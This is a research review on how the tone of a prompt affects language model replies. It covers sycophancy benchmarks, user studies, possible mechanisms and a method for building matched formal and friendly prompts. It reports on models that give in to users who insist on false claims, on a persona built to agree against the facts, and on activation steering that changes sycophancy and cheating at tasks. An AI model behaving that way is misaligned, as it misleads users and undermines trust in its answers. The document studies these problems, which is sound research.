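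A judge model scored each conversation separately for sycophancy and validation, so that the tested model didn't lose points for kindness alone. The tested model failed on sycophancy if, for example, it gave in to the user's repeated insistence that the delay was deliberate. It failed on validation if it ignored the user's frustration, exaggerated it or tried to take over the decision.

With an ordinary system prompt, models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test it. A factual prompt, which told them to put accuracy first, lowered this rate by 24 to 57 percentage points. But the replies became colder. Validation failures rose for all eight models, and the rise was significant for five. Gemini 3.8 Flash's validation failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

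The researchers then wrote a friendly prompt for four of the models. It kept the factual prompt's rules about holding a position under pressure and drawing conclusions in proportion to the evidence, but replaced the neutral tone with moderate warmth and told the model to acknowledge what the user had shared. The table shows how often each model failed on sycophancy.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Friendly prompt with rules on evidence |
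|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

Each of the four models failed on validation in at most two of 110 scenarios with the friendly prompt, compared with 8% to 42% of scenarios with the factual prompt. A developer can therefore ask for warmth and still make a model less sycophantic than it is by default.

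Warmth may still increase sycophancy somewhat, because the factual prompt produced even less of it than the friendly prompt, by 5 to 18 points. This comparison is inconclusive, since the friendly prompt also contains extra guidance that could distract from the rules on evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues also adjusted the friendly prompt by hand to do well under their own scoring system, so it might work less well on other tests.

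The failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers wrote two versions of each type of scenario and, where they could, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. The benchmark also measures only one part of accuracy, which is whether a model gives in to a user. Even if a model passes this test with a friendly prompt, the prompt could still cause errors on plain factual questions, as the warmer prompts did with GPT-4o mini.

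### What people prefer

Users do not necessarily prefer an assistant that maintains its position when they disagree. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini with three personas and with no added persona. The objective persona was instructed to put accuracy and independent judgment before agreement while staying respectful. The soft sycophantic persona was supportive and raised concerns gently, and the hard sycophantic persona agreed with the user even when the facts contradicted them.

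The table shows each persona's accuracy on general knowledge questions, its accuracy on questions about misconceptions after a simulated user had repeatedly challenged its answers, and how often it accepted a user's assumptions without question.

| Persona | General knowledge | Accuracy after challenges | Accepted the user's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% |
| None added | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% |
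| Soft sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% |
| Hard sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% |

The personas hardly differed when the user expressed no opinion, but they differed greatly once a user pushed back. Most of the accuracy tests on polite and rude prompts use only questions in which the user expresses no opinion, so they would miss this effect.

In the first of two user studies, 200 people each discussed three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. The objective assistant received the lowest ratings. It averaged 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the hard sycophantic persona. It also scored lower than the model without a persona on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the model without a persona, which was already quite agreeable.

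People may have disliked being contradicted, or disliked how the objective assistant spoke. The prompts changed agreement and conversational style together, so the study can't separate the two. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks. The participants were discussing opinions, so they were not knowingly choosing wrong answers.

In the second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. People who used the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, while those who used the model without a persona added about 9. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The emails were simple complaints to a shop and a property manager, so there may have been little for frank criticism to improve.

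Companies that design assistants around user ratings could therefore end up rewarding agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI says it aims for "empathetic" and "engaging" models, while Anthropic wants a "warm relationship" with users. They also note that OpenAI reversed an update to ChatGPT's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. OpenAI lets users customize that personality.

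A small study suggests that people want this choice. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had 26 people use three versions of GPT-4.1: one energetic and sociable, one structured and methodical, and one neutral and concise. Each person planned a trip to Turkey, chose a smartphone and checked claims about a detox diet, using a different version for each task.

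No assistant was best overall. The style that participants trusted most and were most willing to hand work to depended on the task. They strongly favored choosing the style themselves or having the assistant adapt it. The methodical assistant is only a rough stand-in for a formal one, because casual language can also be structured and cautious. Most participants were young men who studied or worked in computing, and each pairing of task and assistant had only about nine conversations, too few to recommend a style for a particular task.

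## Why would wording that adds no information change the output?

Nobody has established why tone changes a model's output. The proposed explanations make different predictions, and more than one may be correct. The best supported is conditioning, meaning that a model continues text in the way its training made likely, so the prompt's register affects the kind of reply it gives. The other three are that commands carry implied instructions, that models handle familiar wording better, and that training on people's preferences rewards replies that suit the user's manner.

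| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | Replies resemble the text that usually follows wording of that kind |
| Implied instructions | Tone matters less once every prompt states the required length and format |
| Familiarity | Accuracy rises with the predictability of the wording, whatever its tone |
| Preference training | Models match their users' manner more after this training than before it |

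### The prompt as a clue to what comes next

Language models learn from text such as forum threads, letters and textbooks, where a chatty question tends to get a chatty answer and a formal inquiry a formal one. A model that has learned this pattern gives casual words a higher probability after a casual prompt, even if the user didn't ask for a casual answer. The prompt's tone could also affect accuracy if, for example, careful answers rarely follow insults in the training text.

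Models copy the wording and length of the previous turn, which fits this account. Blevins and colleagues suggest that untuned models copied more words than instruction-tuned models because they were trained only to fit the text they were given, whereas instruction tuning encourages models to add new information.

The results for grammar are more complicated. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalyzed the everyday conversations from that experiment and counted how often a reply reused grammatical patterns from the previous turn, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun. Replies from all 16 models shared more patterns with the real previous turn than with a random turn from another conversation. Part of this overlap may come from staying on the same topic.

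Instruction tuning seems to weaken the influence of the user's phrasing, at least on grammar. When Eberstadt held the number of grammatical patterns in the reply constant, the odds that a tuned model reused a given pattern from the previous turn were about 40% lower than for an untuned one. Without that control, tuned models shared more patterns with the previous turn, but their replies also contained more grammatical material, so they overlapped more with random turns too.

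Van Koevering and Field tested whether copying could explain why hedged requests drew less formal emails and job applications. A request's formality accounted for only 3% to 8% of the variation in the formality of the replies, and they conclude that the models were not simply mirroring the user. A low figure is unsurprising, though, because the requests covered many subjects, which also affect formality. Conditioning also includes more than copying, since a hedged request may suggest a less formal workplace, and the model may write for that workplace without repeating the hedges.

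### Commands and the instructions they imply

A bare command may imply a request for a short answer, but the effect on models seems weak. Between people, "Give the temperature" can imply that a number will do, while "Could you tell me the temperature?" leaves room for conversation. If models respond to this difference as people do, bare commands should get shorter replies. In the largest test of length, they got slightly longer ones. The clearest reductions in length came from prompts that explicitly asked for brevity.

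A command might still affect the answer itself. In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) compared questions ("Do you find this movie review positive?"), orders ("Tell me if you find this movie review positive") and statements ("You find this movie review positive"). They recorded which of the permitted answers the model gave the highest probability, so a chatty or badly formatted reply could not count as an error.

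Prompts phrased as questions or orders usually worked better than statements, but neither was consistently better. OPT 1.3B, a small model, classified 88% of one set of movie reviews correctly with questions, 77% with orders and 65% with statements. But on a set of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 30B scored 72% with statements, 68% with questions and 65% with orders.

Changing a single verb to sound more polite could also affect a model's score. OPT 30B scored 77% on the movie reviews with "can you" and 71% with "could you". In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the two scores differed by only 0.2 points, but that version had been trained on this task, so the result may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

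Mason argues that models treat commands as social acts whose force depends on the language. The main evidence is that models followed one system prompt instruction more evenly across languages after it was rewritten as plain statements. This shift ranked first against those for 21 instructions that were not rewritten, which gives a p-value of 1/22, or 0.045. That is the lowest value the test could produce, and it would have been 0.09 if one of the other instructions had shifted more.

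Mason also removed instructions from the prompt and measured how well Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the rules overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the English version, removing pairs of instructions lowered the average score by 0.116, so the instructions seemed to support one another. In the Spanish version, removing pairs raised it by 0.010, so they seemed to interfere with one another. After Mason turned three of about eleven Spanish commands into statements, removing pairs lowered the score by 0.055. Some of the unchanged instructions also began to help.

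Changes other than grammar could also explain the result, because the rewritten instructions differed in layout and explicitness too. One Spanish command began "Debes usar proactivamente" ("You must proactively use"). Its replacement opened by listing the tool's status as "disponible" ("available"), which is a weaker demand unless the rest of the text restores it. Mason also reports that complicated procedures varied 2.9 times as much between languages as "declarative" rules did, but the examples of declarative rules are "Do X" and "Don't do X", which are commands, so that comparison is about complexity rather than register.

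The experiment used machine translations that no native speaker had checked, three trials per test, and only English user messages. Mason did not test whether the difference between English and Spanish could be due to chance. The study gives people who write system prompts a reason to try short, explicit statements, especially if the prompt will be translated, but it is weak evidence that models respond to authority.

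### Familiar wording

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, proposed that a prompt works better if the model is familiar with its language. Training data is often secret and too large to search easily, so they used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

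N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gives to each token tᵢ, given the tokens before it. Suppose a three-token prompt has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. If a rarer word with a probability of 1/64 replaces the last token, the perplexity doubles to 8.

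Gonen and colleagues wrote a few prompts for each task and expanded them to about 100 or more by paraphrasing and translation. They calculated the perplexity of each prompt together with the text it applied to, averaged over 1,000 examples. The largest OPT model sorted news articles by topic with 40.9% accuracy when the prompt was "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% when it was "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

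On this task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was -0.77, meaning that more predictable prompts strongly tended to do better. Across four models and seven classification tasks, 23 of the 28 correlations were negative, but several were close to zero. For movie reviews, the correlation was slightly positive in three of the four models.

Familiarity may not be the cause of better results, even where the correlation is strong. A request for "the most accurate label" describes the task better than a question about what the news is "regarding". In a word translation task, prompts with quotation marks around the words had both lower perplexity and better results, perhaps because the marks showed where the answer should go. Among prompts with quotation marks, the correlations were weaker, at -0.28 to -0.38.

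Choosing the three most predictable prompts for each task raised accuracy by about two points on average compared with handwritten prompts, but it lowered another model's accuracy on the news task by 12.5 points.

Leidinger and colleagues found no general link between perplexity and accuracy across 550 prompts, five models and six sets of questions. When models judged whether one statement follows from another, lower perplexity, meaning more predictable wording, went with higher accuracy for OPT 30B (a correlation of -0.59) but lower accuracy for LLaMA 30B (+0.46). Rare synonyms such as "appraisal" sometimes worked better than "review". The prompts for a task often differed in only one word or grammatical feature, which may have limited the variation in perplexity and made a link harder to detect.

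The most recent evidence favors common words. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini reword school mathematics problems in simpler, more common words and in more complex, rarer ones. They kept 738 pairs that three annotators all judged to have the same meaning. All three models in the main comparison were about eight percentage points more accurate with the common wording. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 71.5% with the common wording and 63.6% with the rarer wording.

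This is relevant to formality because official prose often uses rarer words. It also fits the losses from harder-to-read questions in systems that search for documents. But the rarer versions were deliberately more complex, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty. Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved a problem in rare wording, it also solved it in common wording. Such a one-sided result is surprising, because small changes in wording usually correct some answers and make others wrong.

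None of these three studies was designed to vary politeness or warmth. If familiarity explains the effect, "please" should do little harm because it is common in requests, while an elaborate insult before an exam question might do more. Testing this would require polite and rude prefixes with the same perplexity.

### Training on people's preferences

After learning to predict text, most chat models go through preference training, in which people or other models compare replies and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters prefer replies that match the tone of the message, such as a warm reply to a warm message, the model could learn to match its users' tone. This incentive is plausible because people in the study of policy discussions rated agreeable assistants higher than an objective one.

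This explanation has not been tested directly. A direct test would compare the same model before and after preference training, using requests that differ only in tone. The closest evidence compares untuned and instruction-tuned models, and it mostly counts against the explanation because the tuned models generally copied less. But those models went through several kinds of training, and copying words or grammar is not the same as matching warmth. Preference training could also teach a model to use the same pleasant tone with everyone, which would weaken the effect of the user's tone.

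### Style inside a small model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. Van Koevering and Field examined the activations in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with 28 layers, to find where it processes the difference between hedged and direct requests.

A simple classifier trained on the activations to distinguish the two styles did no better than chance on the initial token vectors, but was right 96.2% of the time after the first layer and 98.8% after the fifth. The chance-level result is odd, because the average of a prompt's word vectors should already reveal whether it contains words such as "maybe". A classifier's success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Another classifier could guess from the activations, with up to 71.7% accuracy,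 whether the name in an email's sign-off was typical of men or women, yet the name had no effect on the emails.

To look for an effect, the researchers inserted activations from a direct request while the model processed the hedged version. Inserting them in the early layers changed the next-token probabilities most, but the pattern is not very distinctive, since the average change at layer 22 was only 17% smaller than the largest one. The two requests also differed in many words, and the researchers report no control that swaps activations between two requests in the same style. Because they measured only the next token, the result doesn't show that these layers make a whole email less formal.

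In a third test, the researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activations for the hedged and direct styles, then added it at layer 5 while the model wrote. A moderate shift toward hedging produced phrases such as "I'm not sure if" and "I think you're probably". An equal shift toward directness caused formatting errors instead of direct prose, and doubling the shift in either direction produced repetitive nonsense. The activations therefore contain something that can make the model's writing more hesitant, but it overlaps with what the model needs to write coherently.

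### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity that goes with that emotion. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, suggests that such patterns might develop because training pushes models to act like a humanlike character.

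Adding these vectors changed the model's output. In one experiment, the model chose one activity from each pair, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The researchers also found effects on sycophancy and on cheating at tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

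The researchers also compared activity at the end of a user's message with activity just before the reply, using eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood. The two were only weakly correlated (r = 0.11). One user complained that the last response was "completely unhelpful", and Claude's reply began by thanking the user for being direct. The "loving" vector became more active before the reply in all eight cases. A trained habit of responding with care explains this better than copying the user's mood does.

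Earlier wording also affected how the model processed later, identical words. In one pair of prompts, a user said that things in a marriage had been "really hard" or "really good", then described the same anniversary party. Activity in the model's later layers still differed between the two prompts while the model processed the description of the party. A greeting or insult before an exam question could carry over in a similar way, but "hard" and "good" give information about the marriage, so the example does not show that tone alone has this effect.

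*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotions in any deep sense. It reports a similar experiment in which averages of simple word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, also identified the emotion in a story that never named it. For example, a story about a desperate man can mention arrest and unemployment, words that often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text. This criticism does not contradict the experiments in which adding a vector changed the model's choices.

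The experiments described here changed activations directly or measured them. They did not compare the accuracy of answers to polite and rude prompts, so they don't prove that polite users get better answers, although people sometimes cite this kind of research as proof. Where researchers have made that comparison, the differences are mostly small and inconsistent.

### Does tone switch the model into another mode?

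Dobariya and Kumar offer a more specific explanation for the differences in accuracy they found between tones. They conjecture that a prompt's tone determines which of several reasoning modes a model uses, though they call these modes speculative. A rude prompt might trigger longer reasoning, a neutral one a fast mode, and a threat a round of safety checks.

The conjecture conflates two mechanisms. Gemini 2.5 models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many subnetworks and send each token through only a few of them to reduce computation. A "thinking budget" separately limits how much reasoning the model may write before it answers. A token can go through different subnetworks without making the model reason longer, and a model without such subnetworks can still reason at length.

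Their evidence is an initial test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones. Longer reasoning could cause this, but so could longer replies or a busy server. In their later experiment, the length of Flash Lite's visible replies varied widely even with hidden reasoning switched off.

The conjecture can also fit almost any result after the fact, because it allows the same tone to trigger opposite modes. Threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy, supposedly by increasing its reasoning effort, and lowered GPT-5-nano's, supposedly by triggering distracting safety checks. Neutral prompts supposedly put models into a low-effort mode, yet both OpenAI models did best with them on the larger test.

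Dobariya and Kumar say that their idea is hard to test on closed models, but parts of it are testable. Researchers could count the reasoning tokens for each question in each tone, then fix or switch off the reasoning and see whether the differences in accuracy disappear. They could also record which subnetworks process each token in an open mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3. They would need to check whether switching from polite to rude changes the subnetworks used more than rewording a prompt at the same level of politeness does, because any change of words can send tokens to different subnetworks.

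## How can formal and friendly prompts be written so that only the tone differs?

The safest method is to write the task once, copy it unchanged into each prompt, and put the tone in separate sentences that contain no facts or instructions. Otherwise, the formal and friendly versions can differ in other ways that are easy to miss. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered two survey questions about vaccines. Some predictions agreed better with the real answers when the prompt was formal, but the formal prompt also listed each person's details instead of putting them in sentences. When the researchers varied layout and wording separately, the list accounted for most of the gain. On one question, the list raised GPT-5.4-mini's agreement score by 0.102, on a scale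 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the formal wording raised it by only 0.023.

### A procedure

1. Decide which properties to compare. "Friendly" usually means both warmer and more casual than "formal".
2. Write the task, with all its facts and instructions, as one block of text, and copy that block into every prompt.
3. Write several openings for each tone, and neutral openings of the same length.
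4. Check that readers notice the intended tone and that every version has the same correct answer.
5. Settle the prompts and the scoring rules before looking at any results.
6. Send all the versions in mixed order in one session, with the same model and settings.

The last step matters because results can shift over time. When Huang and Lee repeated part of their experiment one to two months later, the formal prompt's effect on GPT-5.4-mini had grown from 0.057 to 0.125. In another test, they mixed the prompt versions for each respondent and finished within about two hours, so any change in the models would have affected all versions equally.

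The table lists what the task block has to hold constant.

| Keep the same | Example of a slip | What the slip could disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Task facts | The friendly version leaves out a price | Accuracy |
| Constraints | Only the formal version sets a word limit | Length and cost |
| Output format | Only one version requires the answer on its own line | Measured accuracy, because a scoring program may miss a correct answer |
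| Permission to reason | Only one version includes "show the calculation" | Accuracy, length and cost |
| Worked examples | The examples match the style of only one version | Accuracy and reply style |
| Order of information | A key fact comes first in one version and last in the other | Accuracy |
| Position of the tone phrase | It opens one prompt and closes the other | Accuracy and reply style |
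| Layout and point of view | One version is a list about "the customer", the other a story about "me" | Accuracy and the advice given |
| The user's opinions | The friendly version includes a guess at the answer | Agreement with the user |

The order of information in a prompt can matter more than its tone. In the vaccine survey, moving a person's political party from the end of the casual profile to the start raised agreement on one question by 0.161 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.122 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, more than switching to the formal prompt did. The position of the tone phrase seems to matter less. Zhao and colleagues put the same emotional sentence before, within or after school mathematics problems, and accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Many reported tone effects are no larger than that, so the tone phrase should still stay in the same position in both prompts.

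### Correcting a first draft

Suppose a researcher wants a model to calculate the price of a four-hour bicycle rental. The correct answer is $27: $12 for the first hour and $5 for each of the other three. Every line in the two drafts below differs in more than tone, even though they read like ordinary formal and friendly versions of the same request.

| Formal draft | Friendly draft | What differs besides tone | Correction |
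|---|---|---|---|
| "Calculate the following charge carefully." | "Good morning! Quick question for you." | One line calls for care and the other suggests haste. The greeting also mentions a time of day in a question about times. | Remove "carefully", "quick" and "morning". |
| "The rate is $12 for the first hour and $5 for each additional hour." | "It's $12 for the first hour, then $5." | Without "each", the $5 could be a single fee, which would make the total $17. | Use one sentence, with "each", in both. |
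| "The rental runs from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m." | "I had the bike from 10 till 2 with my kids." | The children suggest more than one bicycle, and "2" could mean 2 a.m. | Give full times in both and leave out the children. |
| "Show the calculation." | (nothing) | Only the formal draft requests reasoning. | Put the instruction in both. |
| "State the total on the last line." | "What do I owe? $32, right?" | The friendly draft sets no format and suggests a wrong answer. | Use one format in both and remove the guess. |

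After these corrections, the researcher has a matched set:

| Prompt | Full text |
|---|---|
| Formal request | Good day. I request assistance with the following question regarding a rental charge. A shop charges $12 for the first hour of a bicycle rental and $5 for each additional hour. A customer rents one bicycle from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. What is the total charge? Show the calculation, then state the total on the last line. |
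| Friendly request | Hi there! I'd love your help with this question about a rental charge. A shop charges $12 for the first hour of a bicycle rental and $5 for each additional hour. A customer rents one bicycle from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. What is the total charge? Show the calculation, then state the total on the last line. |
| Formal system prompt | You answer customers' questions about bicycle rentals. Use the prices in the customer's message. Correct any mistake the customer makes. Write in a formal, courteous tone. |
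| Friendly system prompt | You answer customers' questions about bicycle rentals. Use the prices in the customer's message. Correct any mistake the customer makes. Write in a friendly, casual tone. |

Both openings have 13 words, and each contains a greeting, a request for help and the subject of the question. The system prompts differ in two adjectives. The formal one doesn't use "professional" because that could suggest expertise, and the friendly one doesn't use "supportive" because that could suggest agreeing with the customer. Both include the rule about correcting mistakes. By contrast, Pulipaka and colleagues' friendly system prompt added guidance on handling emotions, so it differed from their factual prompt in more than tone.

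This set changes formality and warmth together. To separate them, the researcher can add a warm formal opening ("It would be a pleasure to have your assistance with this rental charge.") and a cool casual one ("OK, so I've got a question here, and it's about a rental charge."). These also have 13 words each.

### Why one friendly phrase is not enough

If a study's only friendly wording is "Hi there! I'd love your help", any effect could come from the word "love" or the exclamation mark, and the result might not apply to friendly messages in general. Other friendly openings of the same length include "Hey, hope you're doing well today! Here's a question about a rental charge." and "Thanks so much for helping! I've got a question about a rental charge." One formal alternative is "I wish to submit the following inquiry, which relates to a rental charge."

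Huang and Lee tested two additional formal wordings. They decided beforehand that a wording would reproduce the original result if its effects went in the same direction in at least four of six combinations of model and question. Both wordings met this criterion. Across all three wordings, 17 of the 18 changes in agreement were positive. The size of the effects was less stable. The new wordings differed significantly from the original in six of twelve comparisons on a measure of how closely the predicted spread of answers matched the real one.

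The effect of a persona also depends on its wording. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tested three versions of an instruction telling the model that it was a native speaker of a given language. With all three, the model's advice was more direct and less formal than the native-language replies used for comparison, but the size and statistical significance of the differences varied by version.

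The openings should come from several people working separately, because a model asked for ten paraphrases of one greeting may return ten near copies. Zhao and colleagues compared emotional sentences written by four graduate students with sentences written by GPT-4o. Neither group consistently gave higher accuracy on 219 medical questions, but the students' examples were much milder. For disgust, a student wrote "I find this medical situation deeply troubling", while GPT-4o wrote of feeling "absolutely sick to my stomach". A study that uses only model-written openings may therefore test stronger tones than most users adopt.

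Comparing several formal openings also shows how much the results vary when the tone stays the same. A gap between formal and friendly prompts means little unless it is clearly larger than this variation.

### Matching length

If the friendly opening is twice as long as the formal one, the extra words could cause a difference in the replies. Word counts measure prompt length only roughly, so the researcher should also count tokens with each model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

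Prompts of equal length can still differ in content. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* used prefixes of similar length, but only some of them included requests for short replies. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) had a model write positive, neutral and negative versions of everyday events, with lengths within 20% of each other. In one example, a manager praises a report in the positive version and demands that the writer redo it in the negative one. These versions suit a study of emotional events, but they would not isolate tone because the facts differ too. Matching length can also distort the tone, since a curt command stops being curt when it is padded to 13 words.

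The researcher should also test a neutral opening of the same length and the task with no opening, to help show whether adding any sentence affects the replies. For the rental question, the neutral opening could be "The text below contains one question, and the question concerns a rental charge." If formal, friendly and neutral openings all lower accuracy by two points compared with the task alone, the extra sentence is probably the cause.

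Neutral text still has a register. Trhlik and colleagues found that models reply rather formally to prompts with no stated setting, so the results for a neutral opening may be closer to those for the formal prompt than to those for the friendly one.

### Checking the tone

A formality classifier, a program trained to label text as formal or informal, can screen thousands of prompts quickly, but its labels need careful interpretation. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) examined a standard collection of informal sentences that people had rewritten to be more formal. A classifier accepted 91.1% of about 100,000 rewrites as formal, but only 98 of 1,000 met stricter criteria based on linguistic theory. In that collection, "formal" often means only "more formal than the original".

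Classifiers also transfer poorly to new kinds of text. *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018) reports that an existing classifier's scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with human ratings of the dataset's sentences. Retraining on 5,000 newly rated sentences from each of two subject areas raised the correlation to 0.56. According to *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021), classifiers with high test accuracy often gave the highest score to a different rewriting system than people did. Researchers can use a classifier to discard obvious failures, as Cao and colleagues did with their rewritten questions, but should not rely on it alone.

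A model may judge formality more accurately in some languages than in others. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's formality scores correlated with human ratings at 0.77 in English and 0.80 in German, but only 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. The paper gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the usual agreement between two people. These figures are rough, with only 30 texts per language, but they suggest that a judge that works in English needs a separate check in other languages.

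Human raters should see the prompts in random order, without knowing the labels or the hypothesis. They should score formality, politeness and warmth separately, because a single "niceness" score would not show which of them changed. It also helps to ask raters whether the person writing each prompt seems to want a short, quick or careful answer. If they think the friendly openings call for longer answers, the researcher has found a difference other than tone before running the experiment.

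These ratings show how people read a prompt, which may differ from how a model processes it. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes the property a writer intends from the one a reader perceives, and points out that the reader produces the outcome. In a prompt experiment, the model is the reader. If raters notice a difference in tone but the model's replies do not change, the prompts may still be good and the model may be insensitive to that difference.

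A sentiment score is weaker evidence because it measures whether words sound positive or negative rather than how formal they are. "State the total" and "so what's the total" differ in formality, but neither contains an emotional word. "I regret that I must trouble you with this problem" is formal and courteous, but three of its words usually count as negative. In the July 2026 study of reply length, the flattering prefix, which praised the model's "infinite wisdom", scored 0.95, close to the 0.85 for the very polite prefix, which was a friendly hello.

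Measuring tone in two different ways gives some protection against errors in either measure. Alavi and colleagues repeated their analysis of politeness and reply length with LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists, and got almost the same estimate as with GPT-4 Turbo's labels.

### Checking the meaning

To check that the prompts set the same task, two people who haven't seen the answer key should solve every version independently. If they get $27 from one prompt and $17 from another, the prompts don't match. For open-ended tasks, they can list what each prompt requires and compare the lists.

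*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used automatic checks to compare explanations written in hedged, neutral and confident versions. The versions differed in length by an average of 1.5 tokens. The hedged ones contained more modal verbs and similar words, and the confident ones contained more words expressing certainty. These counts confirm that the intended words changed and that length barely did, but they don't test whether everything else kept its meaning.

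Someone should also read each finished prompt in full to catch mismatched wording. Huang and Lee's formal prompt introduced a question about confidence as a statement to agree with. Correcting that sentence raised the agreement score by 0.038 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it by 0.034 for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither change was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but both were larger than the formal wording's effect on GPT-5.4-mini.

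### Crossing tone with brevity

People who write bluntly often want short answers, so tone and brevity tend to change together. A two-by-two design separates their effects by testing each tone with and without a length limit. The researcher copies the formal and friendly requests from the matched set and adds "Keep the reply under 50 words." to the end of each copy. The reply lengths below, in words, are invented.

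| Request | Brevity not requested | Brevity requested | Change with brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 120 | 40 | -80 |
| Friendly | 150 | 46 | -104 |
| Friendly minus formal | +30 | +6 | -24 |

A main effect is the average effect of one factor across both levels of the other:

main effect of friendly tone = (30 + 6) / 2 = 18 words

main effect of brevity = (-80 - 104) / 2 = -92 words

The interaction is the difference between the two tone effects:

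interaction = 6 - 30 = -24 words

In this example, friendliness adds 30 words when the model can choose the length, but only 6 when the user asks for a short reply. The average of 18 doesn't describe either case well, so a report should give the reply length for all four combinations of tone and brevity. A researcher who compared only the friendly request without the brevity sentence (150 words) and the formal request with it (40 words) would wrongly attribute the whole 110-word difference to tone.

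The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. The friendly replies are 25% longer without the brevity request and 15% longer with it. If the short friendly reply had 50 words instead of 46, both figures would be 25%, and there would be an interaction in words but not in percentages. Elsweiler and colleagues analyzed the logarithm of reply length, which also compares ratios. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

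In practice, layout and wording can interact strongly. Huang and Lee measured the distance between Claude Sonnet 4.6's predicted spread of answers and the real one for the question about whether vaccines are safe. The list layout alone reduced the distance by 0.194, and the formal wording alone reduced it by 0.250. Together they reduced it by 0.253, far less than 0.444, the sum of the two separate effects.

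### Crossing request style with assistant persona

The same design can separate the user's influence from the developer's. The researcher pairs each request in the matched set with each system prompt, which gives four combinations. Raters who can't see the prompts then score the warmth of the replies from 1 to 7. The example scores are also invented.

| Request | Formal persona | Friendly persona |
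|---|---|---|
| Formal | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Friendly | 2.6 | 5.8 |

The friendly request raises warmth by 0.6 points with the formal persona and 0.8 with the friendly one, a main effect of 0.7. The friendly persona raises warmth by 3.0 points with the formal request and 3.2 with the friendly one, a main effect of 3.1. The interaction is 0.2, so the friendly request has about the same effect with either persona.

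The mixed pairs make this calculation possible. If the researcher tested only a formal user with a formal assistant and a friendly user with a friendly assistant, the scores would differ by 3.8 points, but the researcher couldn't tell how much of that came from the user's message and how much from the developer's instruction. Adding brevity as a third factor would double the combinations to eight, and using three openings per tone would bring the total to 24 prompts per task.

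### Can tone be separated from content at all?

One objection to these controls is that removing every difference in meaning between the prompts would leave very little friendliness to test. "Hope you're doing well" is friendly because it shows interest in the other person, and it also invites a reply. "I'd love your help" expresses a feeling that "I request assistance" does not.

Research on how texts affect human readers offers a useful way to state the problem. *Text-Transport* (2023) uses the term "aliasing" for the tendency of one property of a text to occur with others, as optimism does with positive emotion. The "natural" effect of a property includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, define a narrower "isolated" effect. Adapted to prompts, it is:

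isolated effect = average over c of [ Y(friendly, c) - Y(formal, c) ]

Here c is everything in the prompt except its tone, and Y is the outcome, such as reply length. The average uses the same mix of content for both tones, whereas a natural effect uses the content that usually comes with each tone.

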